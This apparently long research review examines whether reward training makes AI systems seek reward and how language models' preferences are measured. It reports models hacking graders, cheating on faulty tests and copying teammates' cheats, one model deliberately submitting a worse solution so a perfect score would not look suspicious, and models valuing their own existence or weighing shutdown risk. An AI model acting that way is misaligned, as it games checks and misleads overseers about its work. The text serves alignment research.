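The same reasoning applies to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The button has so far strengthened computations about rubbish, so even if the robot discovers what the button does, it has no tendency yet to press it. A robot with enough foresight would also have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of binning rubbish.

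Turner answers the objection that training must favour systems that seek reward because it keeps whatever earns reward. Turner points out that evolution kept whatever spread genes, yet people do not generally make spreading their genes their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

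This reply shows that training need not produce reward-seekers, but gives no reason to think it won't. Reward-seeking may also become more likely when a system trains on many different tasks. An interest in tidy rooms helps only with tidying, and an interest in rhyme only with poetry, but an interest in what the grader rewards helps with both. It also helps when the grader makes mistakes, because a policy that follows the grader then gets more reward than one that does the task properly. Turner mentioned the effect of varied tasks but thought that reward would still be only one of many things a system might come to value.

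In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient training, the kind in the rubbish-sorting example, which doesn't give the policy a model of the world to plan with. The original essay also left open what happens when developers start from a language model. Such a model has already trained on text about rewards, exams and graders, so reward training can strengthen its thoughts about reward from the start.

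### Systems that follow reward

Turner's restricted claim does not cover systems such as AlphaZero that search for high predicted reward when they act. But even these systems may not want the reward button pressed. AlphaZero has no move that would change how it counts a win, just as the chess program has no move that would unplug its opponent's computer. A planner could prefer tampering with its reward signal to winning only if it represented that signal and ways of influencing it.

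Policy-gradient training can also produce a policy that follows reward. Suppose a machine has two levers. The left lever normally pays out 80 per cent of the time and the right lever 20 per cent, but before each session there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody has swapped them. A simple network that receives no information learns to pull the left lever, and after a swap it keeps doing so until engineers retrain the network.

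A network that also receives a record of its recent payouts can do better. After three losses in a row, a swap (0.01 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.005) is still less likely than bad luck (0.99 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.008). After four, a swap is more likely (about 0.004 against 0.002). A well-trained network would therefore change levers at about this point, even though its weights stay fixed. It has learned a procedure for finding reward that was not part of the method used to train it.

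This network responds flexibly to reward, but it can only choose between two levers, so its behavior can't show whether it would open the machine and take the coins if it could.

Another reply to Turner is that a learner uses reward as a measure of success to decide what to pursue. For example, a diner who already likes one restaurant has to weigh a reliable meal there against the chance that a new place is better. That comparison seems to need a common scale, and a system that keeps learning throughout its life constantly faces such comparisons. On this view, reward does more than push the diner towards particular meals, but the diner still pursues dinner rather than a high reading on the scale. The argument is weaker for most current models, because their weights stay fixed during use.

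In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes how learned desires and reward might fit together. Byrnes pictures an agent that plans according to its desires and a simple-minded demon that edits them. If the agent desires an outcome at 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. Together, they work towards higher reward, but the agent on its own pursues whatever the demon has taught it to desire.

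Such an agent could come to desire reward itself if it was thinking about the reward signal when an unexpected reward arrived. Byrnes argues that this may not happen, because the desire that forms first tends to persist. A child learns that eating sweets predicts a certain reward, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. By then the sweets already predict it accurately, so there is no prediction error left to make the brain signals desirable.

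Byrnes thinks a system is more likely to want reward weakly, along with many other things, than to want only reward. People seem to be like this, since most want to feel good but also care about other things. If Byrnes is right, it is better to ask how much else a system would give up for reward than just whether it wants reward.

### Three policies with one training record

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right end, a policy could do well by seeking the coin, the right end or the reward. The table shows what each of these policies would do, assuming that it can reach every part of the level and knows what earns points.

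| Level | Seeks the coin | Seeks the right-hand end | Seeks reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end, worth 10 points | Runs right to the coin | Runs right to the coin | Runs right to the coin |
| Coin halfway along, worth 10 points | Takes the coin | Runs past the coin | Takes the coin |
| Coin halfway along, worth nothing, and a lever at the left-hand end worth 10 points | Takes the coin | Runs past the coin | Pulls the lever |

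During training, the three policies make the same moves and earn the same points, so the training procedure treats them alike and an observer can't tell them apart. Moving the coin identifies the policy that seeks the right-hand end, but only the lever distinguishes the policy that seeks the coin from the one that seeks reward. This ambiguity is milder than the one Armstrong and Mindermann described, because testing the policies in new situations can resolve much of it.

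Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the test with the moved coin. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies skilfully.

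How often an agent gets the coin is weak evidence of whether it is looking for the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the small difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall by making the wall passable. The agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. The system also had a critic, a component that estimated future reward during training. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The same training process had therefore taught two parts of the system to track different things, and neither part tracked the coin.

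The agent became much better at seeking the coin when the researchers placed it randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make an agent seek coins anywhere.

In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so each key the agent gathered let it open another chest. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to gather keys it could never use. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

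These agents were not pursuing reward, since the coin was still worth 10 points when they ran past it. Their behavior supports Turner's claim, but it is weak evidence about more sophisticated systems, because these agents saw only the pixels of a game and had little opportunity to learn that rewards existed.

### Language models that exploit their graders

A language model can reason about how its work will be scored, and can sometimes find the program that scores it. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score through a flaw in the grading. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. The model might do this because it has the goal of being rewarded, because training made the trick a habit, or because something in its current context suggests or permits it.

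In 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production training, the training developers use for their actual products. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's finding that rewarding models for behaviour their developers did not intend can make them misbehave more widely. Højmark and colleagues think this happens because the models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task.

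A narrow habit of cheating on tests would not spread in this way, so the models had learned something broader. They may have learned to seek reward, or they may have learned to act like the sort of system that breaks rules. Such a system would also misbehave elsewhere, whether or not it was rewarded for doing so. Developers can reduce the spread by wording the training instructions so that the exploit is permitted. The reward is the same either way, which suggests that what a model learns depends partly on how the context presents the exploit.

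Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, define "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task as described. They studied what OpenAI's o3 model wrote while reasoning, using copies saved during a stage of training that aimed only at capability, before any safety training. As this stage went on, the model reasoned more about rewards and searched more often for a grader. In one test, the share of answers with such reasoning rose steadily while the answers stayed about the same length, so the increase was not just a result of the model writing more.

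This reasoning shows that the model represented its grader, but not that it valued the grader's approval. A job applicant may think hard about what an interviewer wants to hear only because she wants the job. A model might similarly seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights, or it might seek approval for its own sake. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say these motives may be hard to tell apart. They also report that successful reward hacking stayed very rare in this part of training, and that the model showed no misaligned behaviour on a selection of tests from Anthropic's 2025 study.

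In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the user asks for one kind of number, odd or even, but a hint about the grading indicates that the other kind will score. A copy of the model from late in training followed the hint more often than an early copy or the released o3. It sometimes still did so after the researchers told it they didn't want this. When they wrote the hint in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, the model worked out what it meant and followed it.

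Decoding a hint takes effort and ingenuity, so a fixed habit is an unlikely explanation. But the model may have treated decoding the hint as the real task. Its reasoning was often convoluted, and when the researchers warned that humans would review any use of the hint, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff. One of the researchers later wrote that they could not tell what kind of motive the model had.

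### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks reward should behave differently once it believes that its grader rewards something else. Højmark and colleagues tested this on the same o3 training run. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

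The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, so neither copy had an example of a model to imitate. The researchers had to give the grader and the leadership conflicting preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that everyone else likes it too. If the model then changed its behaviour to please its users, an observer would mistake this for reward-seeking.

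Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Saved copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

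The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Before it read any documents, it usually broke the promise, about as often as the copy in the 87 per cent condition. The largest change therefore came from learning that the grader rewards honesty, which led the model to keep the promise.

Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests on trivial choices of coding style, such as whether a program uses single or double quotation marks. A style that already appears 98 per cent of the time can rise by only two percentage points, so they converted each rate p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and measured the gap between two rates as the difference in their log-odds. The gaps in the promise test are about 0.7 for the early model and 4.2 for the late one. In the style tests, the gap in the grader's favour also grew during training, while gaps between other authorities,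 such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

Neither a learned trick nor a general tendency to obey whatever authority the documents mention can easily explain these results. The researchers also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the test files. Its use of one coding style shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The documents never mentioned test files, so the model had learned more than how to edit them.

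This is the best evidence so far that training by reward can make a model pursue its grader's approval. But the rise during training comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The method cannot show whether a model values approval for its own sake or for what approval brings.

Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training, so that representation helped drive the model's decisions. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".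 This choice is hard to explain as a simple desire for the highest score.

A sceptical essay, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". It argues that much of the annoying behaviour in everyday use comes from the reflexes. For example, a user can get a model to agree that nobody wants it to exaggerate its success, yet the model will keep exaggerating. A system trying to please the user, or even a careless judge, ought to stop. The essay also accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, so the same model may have both reflexes and a more flexible pursuit of approval.

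### Cheating that spreads between agents

Context can change a model's behaviour without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which AI agents worked on programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

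In the main model, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The models' weights stayed fixed, so no reward had strengthened the behaviour between conditions.

The agents could have been seeking acceptance. When a single sentence stated that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. But most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected, even though doing so was unlikely to gain acceptance. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and that any cheat, accepted or not, shows agents a method that works.

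Another experiment suggests that permission explains cheating better than a desire for acceptance does, at least in some models. When Vaid added a note to the accepted record admitting that the test was faulty, cheating by GPT-4.1 fell from 86 to 44 per cent. The cheat would still have passed the test, so an agent that cared only about acceptance would have had no reason to cheat less. In the main model, however, the same note reduced cheating only from 95 to 81 per cent.

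The effect also faded when the context changed. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. A lasting goal of being rewarded would depend less on what was in the conversation. Training still shapes how a model responds to a given context. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

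### What would count as a preference for reward

Turner's essay calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, which could be the core of a test. The coffee-making robot would be a reward optimiser if it reliably chose five stars for an empty cup over making a good coffee that nobody rates.

A single choice of this kind could still be a habit, so evidence that a system wants reward should also show it pursuing reward by means that training never strengthened. Suppose a coding agent has learned to cheat by recognising test questions. Engineers then make its score depend on filling in a form it has never seen, which takes so long that the agent cannot also finish its program. They give it no example to copy and tell it that the user wants the program.

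| What drives the agent | What it does | What it does if the form stops affecting its score |
|---|---|---|
| A learned habit | Keeps trying to recognise test questions | The same |
| A preference for completing the task | Writes the program and ignores the form | The same |
| A preference for reward | Fills in the form and leaves the program unfinished | Abandons the form and looks for whatever now affects the score |

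The engineers would need to repeat the test in different settings, because an agent that fills in the form only after seeing a teammate do so may just be responding to context. They could also vary what the agent has to give up for a higher score. An agent that gives up a tidy layout but won't give up a working program has the weak desire for reward that Byrnes expects.

The engineers could test whether the agent values reward for its own sake by convincing it that its score no longer affects its training or future use. An agent that sought reward only to protect another goal would then have no reason to fill in the form, while one that valued reward itself would keep filling it in.

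The o3 results meet part of this standard. The late model changed its conduct to suit a newly acquired belief about the grader, and when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up the task to keep its promise. But a model might favour honesty for other reasons, and the documents may have made honesty more salient. Choosing single quotation marks to please a grader is harder to explain otherwise, but that choice doesn't interfere with the task.

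The hardest part of such a test is getting the model to believe the setup. Højmark and colleagues found that when they simply stated a grader's preference in the instructions, models sometimes recognised a test and chose the answer they thought would look best. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote code in the style that users preferred. A model that sought its evaluators' approval could do the same, and would then appear not to care about reward.

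## What experiments show about preferences in language models

Reward is only one of the things a language model might prefer. Researchers have also offered models thousands of choices between other outcomes, from saving pandas to sorting lists of words, to look for preferences. These choices are better evidence of a preference if they are consistent, if the model still makes them when it has to carry out what it chose, and if they affect what it does in other situations.

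### Choices that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each option.

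They then fitted a utility function to these results. In their version, the utility of each option varies randomly around an average, which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that a model picks x over y is:

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an option's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x over y Φ(1) ≈ 84 per cent of the time. When the fitted numbers predict most of a model's choices, those choices come close to following a single ranking.

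The fit improved as models grew, and circular choices became rarer. A model that answered at random would rank three options in a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have developed value systems, some of which rank the model's own existence above human well-being.

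They also argue that this coherence is more than repetition of the training text, since copied opinions need not form a single ranking. But that text already contains a rough ranking, in which nearly everyone puts saving lives above receiving a parrot. A model that predicted how a sensible person would answer would also be fairly consistent.

### Threats in a points game

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether models would give up something to avoid a threat. Eight models each played a game, choosing 1, 2 or 3 and receiving that many points. The researchers told each model that its goal was to maximise its points, but that choosing 3 would also bring a penalty, with a severity from 0 to 10. The penalties were less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion. In another version, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers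 ran each version 50 times at each level.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether language models would give up points to avoid a risk of being deleted. A model that prefers not to be deleted should take the three points on offer when there is no risk and stop taking them as the risk grows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this, switching when the chance of deletion reached 50 per cent. But only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and test version showed what the researchers call meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. The researchers conclude that current systems lack unified preferences.

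Their detailed results are less negative. In 11 of the other 17 combinations, the share of answers that went to the model's main option varied by more than 70 percentage points across the levels. The researchers still classed these trade-offs as weak because the change was not steady. That rule is strict, since a share based on 50 answers can easily move several points by chance. In 14 of the 26 combinations without a trade-off, the main option's share was the same at every level. A model that always takes the three points is ignoring the penalty, but its choices are consistent.

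The models might have avoided penalties only to keep earning points in later rounds. To check this, the researchers repeated the game and told the models it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost exactly as before. GPT-4o began to avoid oversight at a severity of about 4 instead of 7, although oversight could no longer make it lose any points. Only GPT-5's behavior gave the explanation some support, because it stopped responding reliably to the threat of restricted capabilities.

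The game is a harder test than asking a model to compare outcomes, because a preference affects the model's play only if it outweighs an explicit instruction. A junior doctor may prefer sleeping to working at night and still turn up for every night shift. Models could therefore rank outcomes consistently when asked, as Mazeika and colleagues found, but rarely act on that ranking when told to pursue something else. They may also have treated the threats as fiction, which would have been correct because the researchers had no way to carry them out.

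### Position and wording

Many models favour an option because of where it appears in the question. Suppose a model choosing between two options, A and B, always answers "A". If option A is always a parrot, the model will seem to prefer parrots. If the researchers ask in both orders and average the results, every option will win half the time and the model will seem indifferent.

Averaging keeps the habit from being mistaken for a preference, but it doesn't show whether a model has no preferences or has preferences that the habit hides. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more decisive answers, which may therefore mean that these models have more preferences or that they have less of the habit.

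Prompt wording can mislead researchers too. In the points game, only Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities changed both smoothly and strongly. But the prompt described the scale of that penalty in terms of shutdown, so it is unclear whether the model was avoiding restricted capabilities or shutdown.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers to general questions with their choices in specific cases, and found that a minor change in the prompt often reversed the choice. For example, they first asked a model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a self-driving car should swerve away from five pedestrians and hit one person. In another version, the car would hit two people.

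Some of these reversals are not inconsistencies. A person could reasonably accept one death to save five people but not to save two. Another general question is whether people value looks over money in a partner. In the follow-up, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000 a year and has to choose between Veronica and Flora. The first answer is a belief about people in general and the second is a guess about Peter, so a mismatch between them is weak evidence about what the model prefers.

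### Tasks that the model has to perform

In all these experiments, the model's choice had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, by contrast, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten developers carry out the tasks they chose. The paper defines a preference as a stable disposition to choose one kind of thing over another, so it doesn't need to settle whether the models are conscious.

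In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or putting words in alphabetical order. Others were creative, such as writing metaphors or inventing joke meanings for acronyms. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models usually picked the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. A preference for writing less would not explain this difference by itself.

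This difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that do not reason, though the second correlation could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues call this behaviour tedium aversion and point out that it is bad for business, since many customers want AI for this sort of work. But the models may have been avoiding mistakes. Every temperature has a correct conversion, so a longer list creates more chances for error, whereas a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. Researchers could test this with a task that is tedious but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying the same word 100 times.

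In another experiment, 20 models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the question-and-answer website Quora, but the researchers wrote 20 more to prompt the kind of essay that models produce when told to write whatever they like. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the others. Questions about explaining concepts and solving technical problems came next. All the models tended to avoid ethical judgements and product recommendations.

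The researchers also estimated how much particular features of a question mattered, using the chess rating scale. On this scale, a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing.

| Feature of the question | Effect on its rating | Chance of being chosen over a similar question without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| An answer could easily cause harm | −120 | 33% |
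| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call a model's avoidance of unwelcome answers covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the question instead of flattering the person who asked it. Training on human ratings might explain this if raters mark down answers they don't want to hear. However, assistants rarely choose their questions, and the experiment does not show whether they give worse answers to questions they would rather avoid.

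Models from different companies had similar preferences. Ratings of question types had a correlation of 0.79 for a typical pair of models. The correlation was lower, around 0.5 to 0.6, when models chose between professional tasks and started work on one. Among these tasks, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest.

More capable models also made fewer circular choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and circularity. Position bias explains some of this. Each pair appeared in a random order, so a model that always picked the first option was in effect choosing at random. When the most biased models were excluded, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues reply that choices distorted by position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is true,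 but the trend for professional tasks may then show only that position affects better models less.

It is debatable how much the requirement to do the task adds. Economists use such designs because people who dislike boring work have a reason to choose honestly if they will have to do it. A model has that reason only if it already cares which task it does, which is what the experiment is meant to test. Still, the requirement means that the model's choice has an effect and is not just an answer to a hypothetical question, because a user would receive 80 sorted words instead of 160.

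Anthropic has run preference tests on its own models. According to Wang and colleagues, the system cards (reports Anthropic publishes about its models) for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover five aspects of a task: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. These tests involve only Claude models, so they can't show which preferences are specific to Anthropic's training.

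### What models report and what they choose

Asking a model to describe its preferences is much easier than inferring them from its choices, but the description may be wrong. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using simplified medical cases in which the answers did not affect any patient's treatment.

For each case, a model estimated the probability that the patient was ill. Separately, it chose whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then worked out which penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral would best explain the model's choices.

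Suppose these costs are 1, 4 and 0.5, and the model thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the patient is ill.

- Diagnosing the illness has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.
- Ruling it out has an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.
- Deferring costs 0.5.

The model should therefore defer. If its estimate of the chance were 60 per cent, diagnosing would have an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and would be the best choice.

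Measuring beliefs separately helps address Hausman's objection that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. This approach works only if the probability a model states is close to the one it uses to decide. Yamin and colleagues found that moderate errors in the stated probabilities would barely change their results.

The table shows the percentage of decisions that each set of costs explained.

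| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices | Costs inferred when the question included the model's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The inferred costs explained more decisions than the reported ones for every model, though only slightly more for Llama. Some of these decisions were easy to explain, because under certain conditions the models deferred almost every time, and a very low cost of deferral is enough to account for that.

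The last column is harder to reconcile with a stable preference. Adding the model's own estimate to the question gave the model no new information about the patient, yet it became more decisive, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The inferred costs therefore describe how a model responds to one way of asking and may not describe a lasting attitude to missed illnesses.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

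We might expect a model to work harder for outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to its choices, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The outcomes included saving people of various religions or countries, saving animals, and adopting government policies.

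The fitted functions predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held out for testing. Many of these choices were easy to predict, because the options often differed in how many lives they would save and the models nearly always ranked saving more above saving fewer. But the functions also predicted 92.1 per cent of choices between policies, which had no such numbers.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in another it came from the bottom third. Three other models judged which text was better without knowing which outcome went with each.

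The researchers also tested whether other changes to the prompt affected quality.

| Text | Compared with | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a preferred outcome | Written for a less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Written after an instruction to try hard | Written without that instruction | 76.8% |
| Written after being called "world-class" | Written after being called "skilled" | 61.2% |
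| Written for a harmful outcome | Written with no outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

These figures leave out ties, which made up more than half of the comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes. Among the remaining comparisons, the result was indistinguishable from chance.

The models wrote better when told to try hard, so they had room to improve. Larger differences in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. They wrote no better when the outcome at stake was saving 1,000 people than when the prompt mentioned no outcome. In a separate check, models solved 57.7 per cent of programming problems when a preferred outcome was at stake and 59.5 per cent when a less preferred one was.

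Telling a model to try hard may work because it changes the user's request. When told this, the models wrote longer texts with rarer words, which is a reasonable response to a demand for an outstanding essay. The sponsor's offer does not change the request. The prompts also included an instruction to focus solely on the topic, which an obedient model might follow by ignoring the sponsor. It might also treat the sponsor as probably made up.

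These explanations would reduce the significance of the result but not eliminate it. A person who cared about saving 1,000 lives would probably make an extra effort even if there were only a small chance that the offer was real.

### Why harmful outcomes make a difference

The models did write worse when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes they expected developers had trained models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before comparing the texts. The effect was largest for grant summaries. Summaries written for a harmful outcome won only 29.9 per cent of the time, and they were shorter and had weaker plans for managing risks and measuring results.

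Consequences can therefore affect a model's work even when nobody tells it to consider them. But ranking an outcome low did not generally make the models write worse for it than for outcomes they ranked high. The low-ranked outcomes included a nationwide ban on abortion, which most of the models placed among the three worst policies.

A model might deliberately write badly to prevent the harm, or the mention of something harmful might trigger a cautious style that has nothing to do with who wins the competition. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could mention the same harmful project but say that the sponsor will fund it whoever wins. A model trying to prevent harm would then have no reason to write badly, while a model merely reacting to the words would still do so.

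### Advice, refusals and persistence

Preferences might influence some kinds of behaviour more than others. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs. The resulting rankings were very similar to those the models gave when asked to rank half of the recipients directly, with correlations of about 0.91.

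In separate conversations, the models advised users on where to donate, and this advice correlated closely with the models' own rankings (0.94 to 0.98). This is weaker evidence of motivation than it sounds, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question. A model could give matching answers to both whether or not it was motivated by what it ranked highly.

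Refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to express a ranking by refusing. All five models more often refused to give donation advice when a recipient was low in their ranking. Three also differed in how often they gave personal choice as a reason, doing so in 96 to 99 per cent of refusals for the recipients they ranked highest and 51 to 61 per cent for those they ranked lowest. A user who saw only one refusal could not tell that it was related to the model's ranking.

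The effect mostly disappeared when the models were given tasks. Slama and colleagues gave them reading questions and told them that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate and two showed no clear difference. The largest gain described was from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, although they did not run enough trials to detect a small one.

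They suggest two explanations. Training models to be helpful may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect their work, in which case the preferences could reappear when it is less clear what helpfulness requires. Or the rankings may be associations learned from text, which shape what a model says about a charity without being goals.

*Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, reports that when a task with many steps led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. Persistence may be easier to influence than quality, because a model working step by step has to keep deciding whether to continue, whereas a model writing an essay never separately decides how good the essay should be.

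Preferences fitted to one set of choices can also fail to predict another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to use models' answers to earlier questions to predict how they would play games. The researchers looked only at the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would gain for itself, the outcome a simple theory of self-interest would start with.

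### Whose preferences the tests measure

A preference found in these tests could belong to the network, to the assistant character that developers train it to play, or to the people whose writing it learned from. Similarly, an actor who orders a whisky on stage may not drink alcohol, and the line may reflect the playwright's tastes more than the character's.

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found a way to distinguish the network from the character. They gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each word. On its public website, GPT-4o matched its own name with good words and Gemini's with bad ones in 98 per cent of cases. When the researchers used the same model through a programming interface, without it being told its name, the figure was 53 per cent, close to chance.

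They then added a line to the instructions identifying the model as ChatGPT, and the preference for GPT returned, at 94 per cent. When the line identified the model as Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2 per cent, so GPT-4o favoured Gemini almost every time. Models even favoured Kingo, a system that does not exist, when told they were Kingo.

The network's weights were the same throughout, so they contain a tendency to favour whatever name the model has been given, not a fixed bias towards GPT. Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not just playing a part, because Gemini's bias did not change when the instructions also told it to be neutral. That makes deliberate acting less likely, but the models could still have been playing a character that was unintentionally biased.

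Other preferences may depend less on the character. Slama and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' values stayed much the same whatever character the prompt assigned. A ranking that stays the same across characters is a better candidate for a preference of the network itself, though it could also come from opinions that most human writers share.

Human writing could easily explain some of the results, since people often complain about tedious work. It is a less obvious explanation for what models write when they can choose any topic. Wang and colleagues had each of 20 models write 20 essays on topics of its choice, and a language model that sorted the essays labelled 336 of the 400 "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common themes. People would presumably write about a wider range of topics, but the researchers did not ask any people to write essays for comparison.

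The models behaved less similarly when they also had tools. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Wang and colleagues could not tell which preferences assistant training had added, because they had no access to the networks from before that training. If a network without assistant training avoided tedious tasks when it continued a story about a lazy clerk but not one about a diligent clerk, the aversion would belong to the character. If it avoided them in both stories, the aversion would more plausibly belong to the network.

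### Ranking outcomes without working for them

DeepSeek V3.2, one of the models Zhou and Ackerman tested, ranked saving 60 people far above saving one jellyfish. If such a ranking doesn't affect how well a model works, most people would hesitate to say that the model wants the people saved. Theories of desire and preference give different reasons for hesitating, and some give no reason to hesitate.

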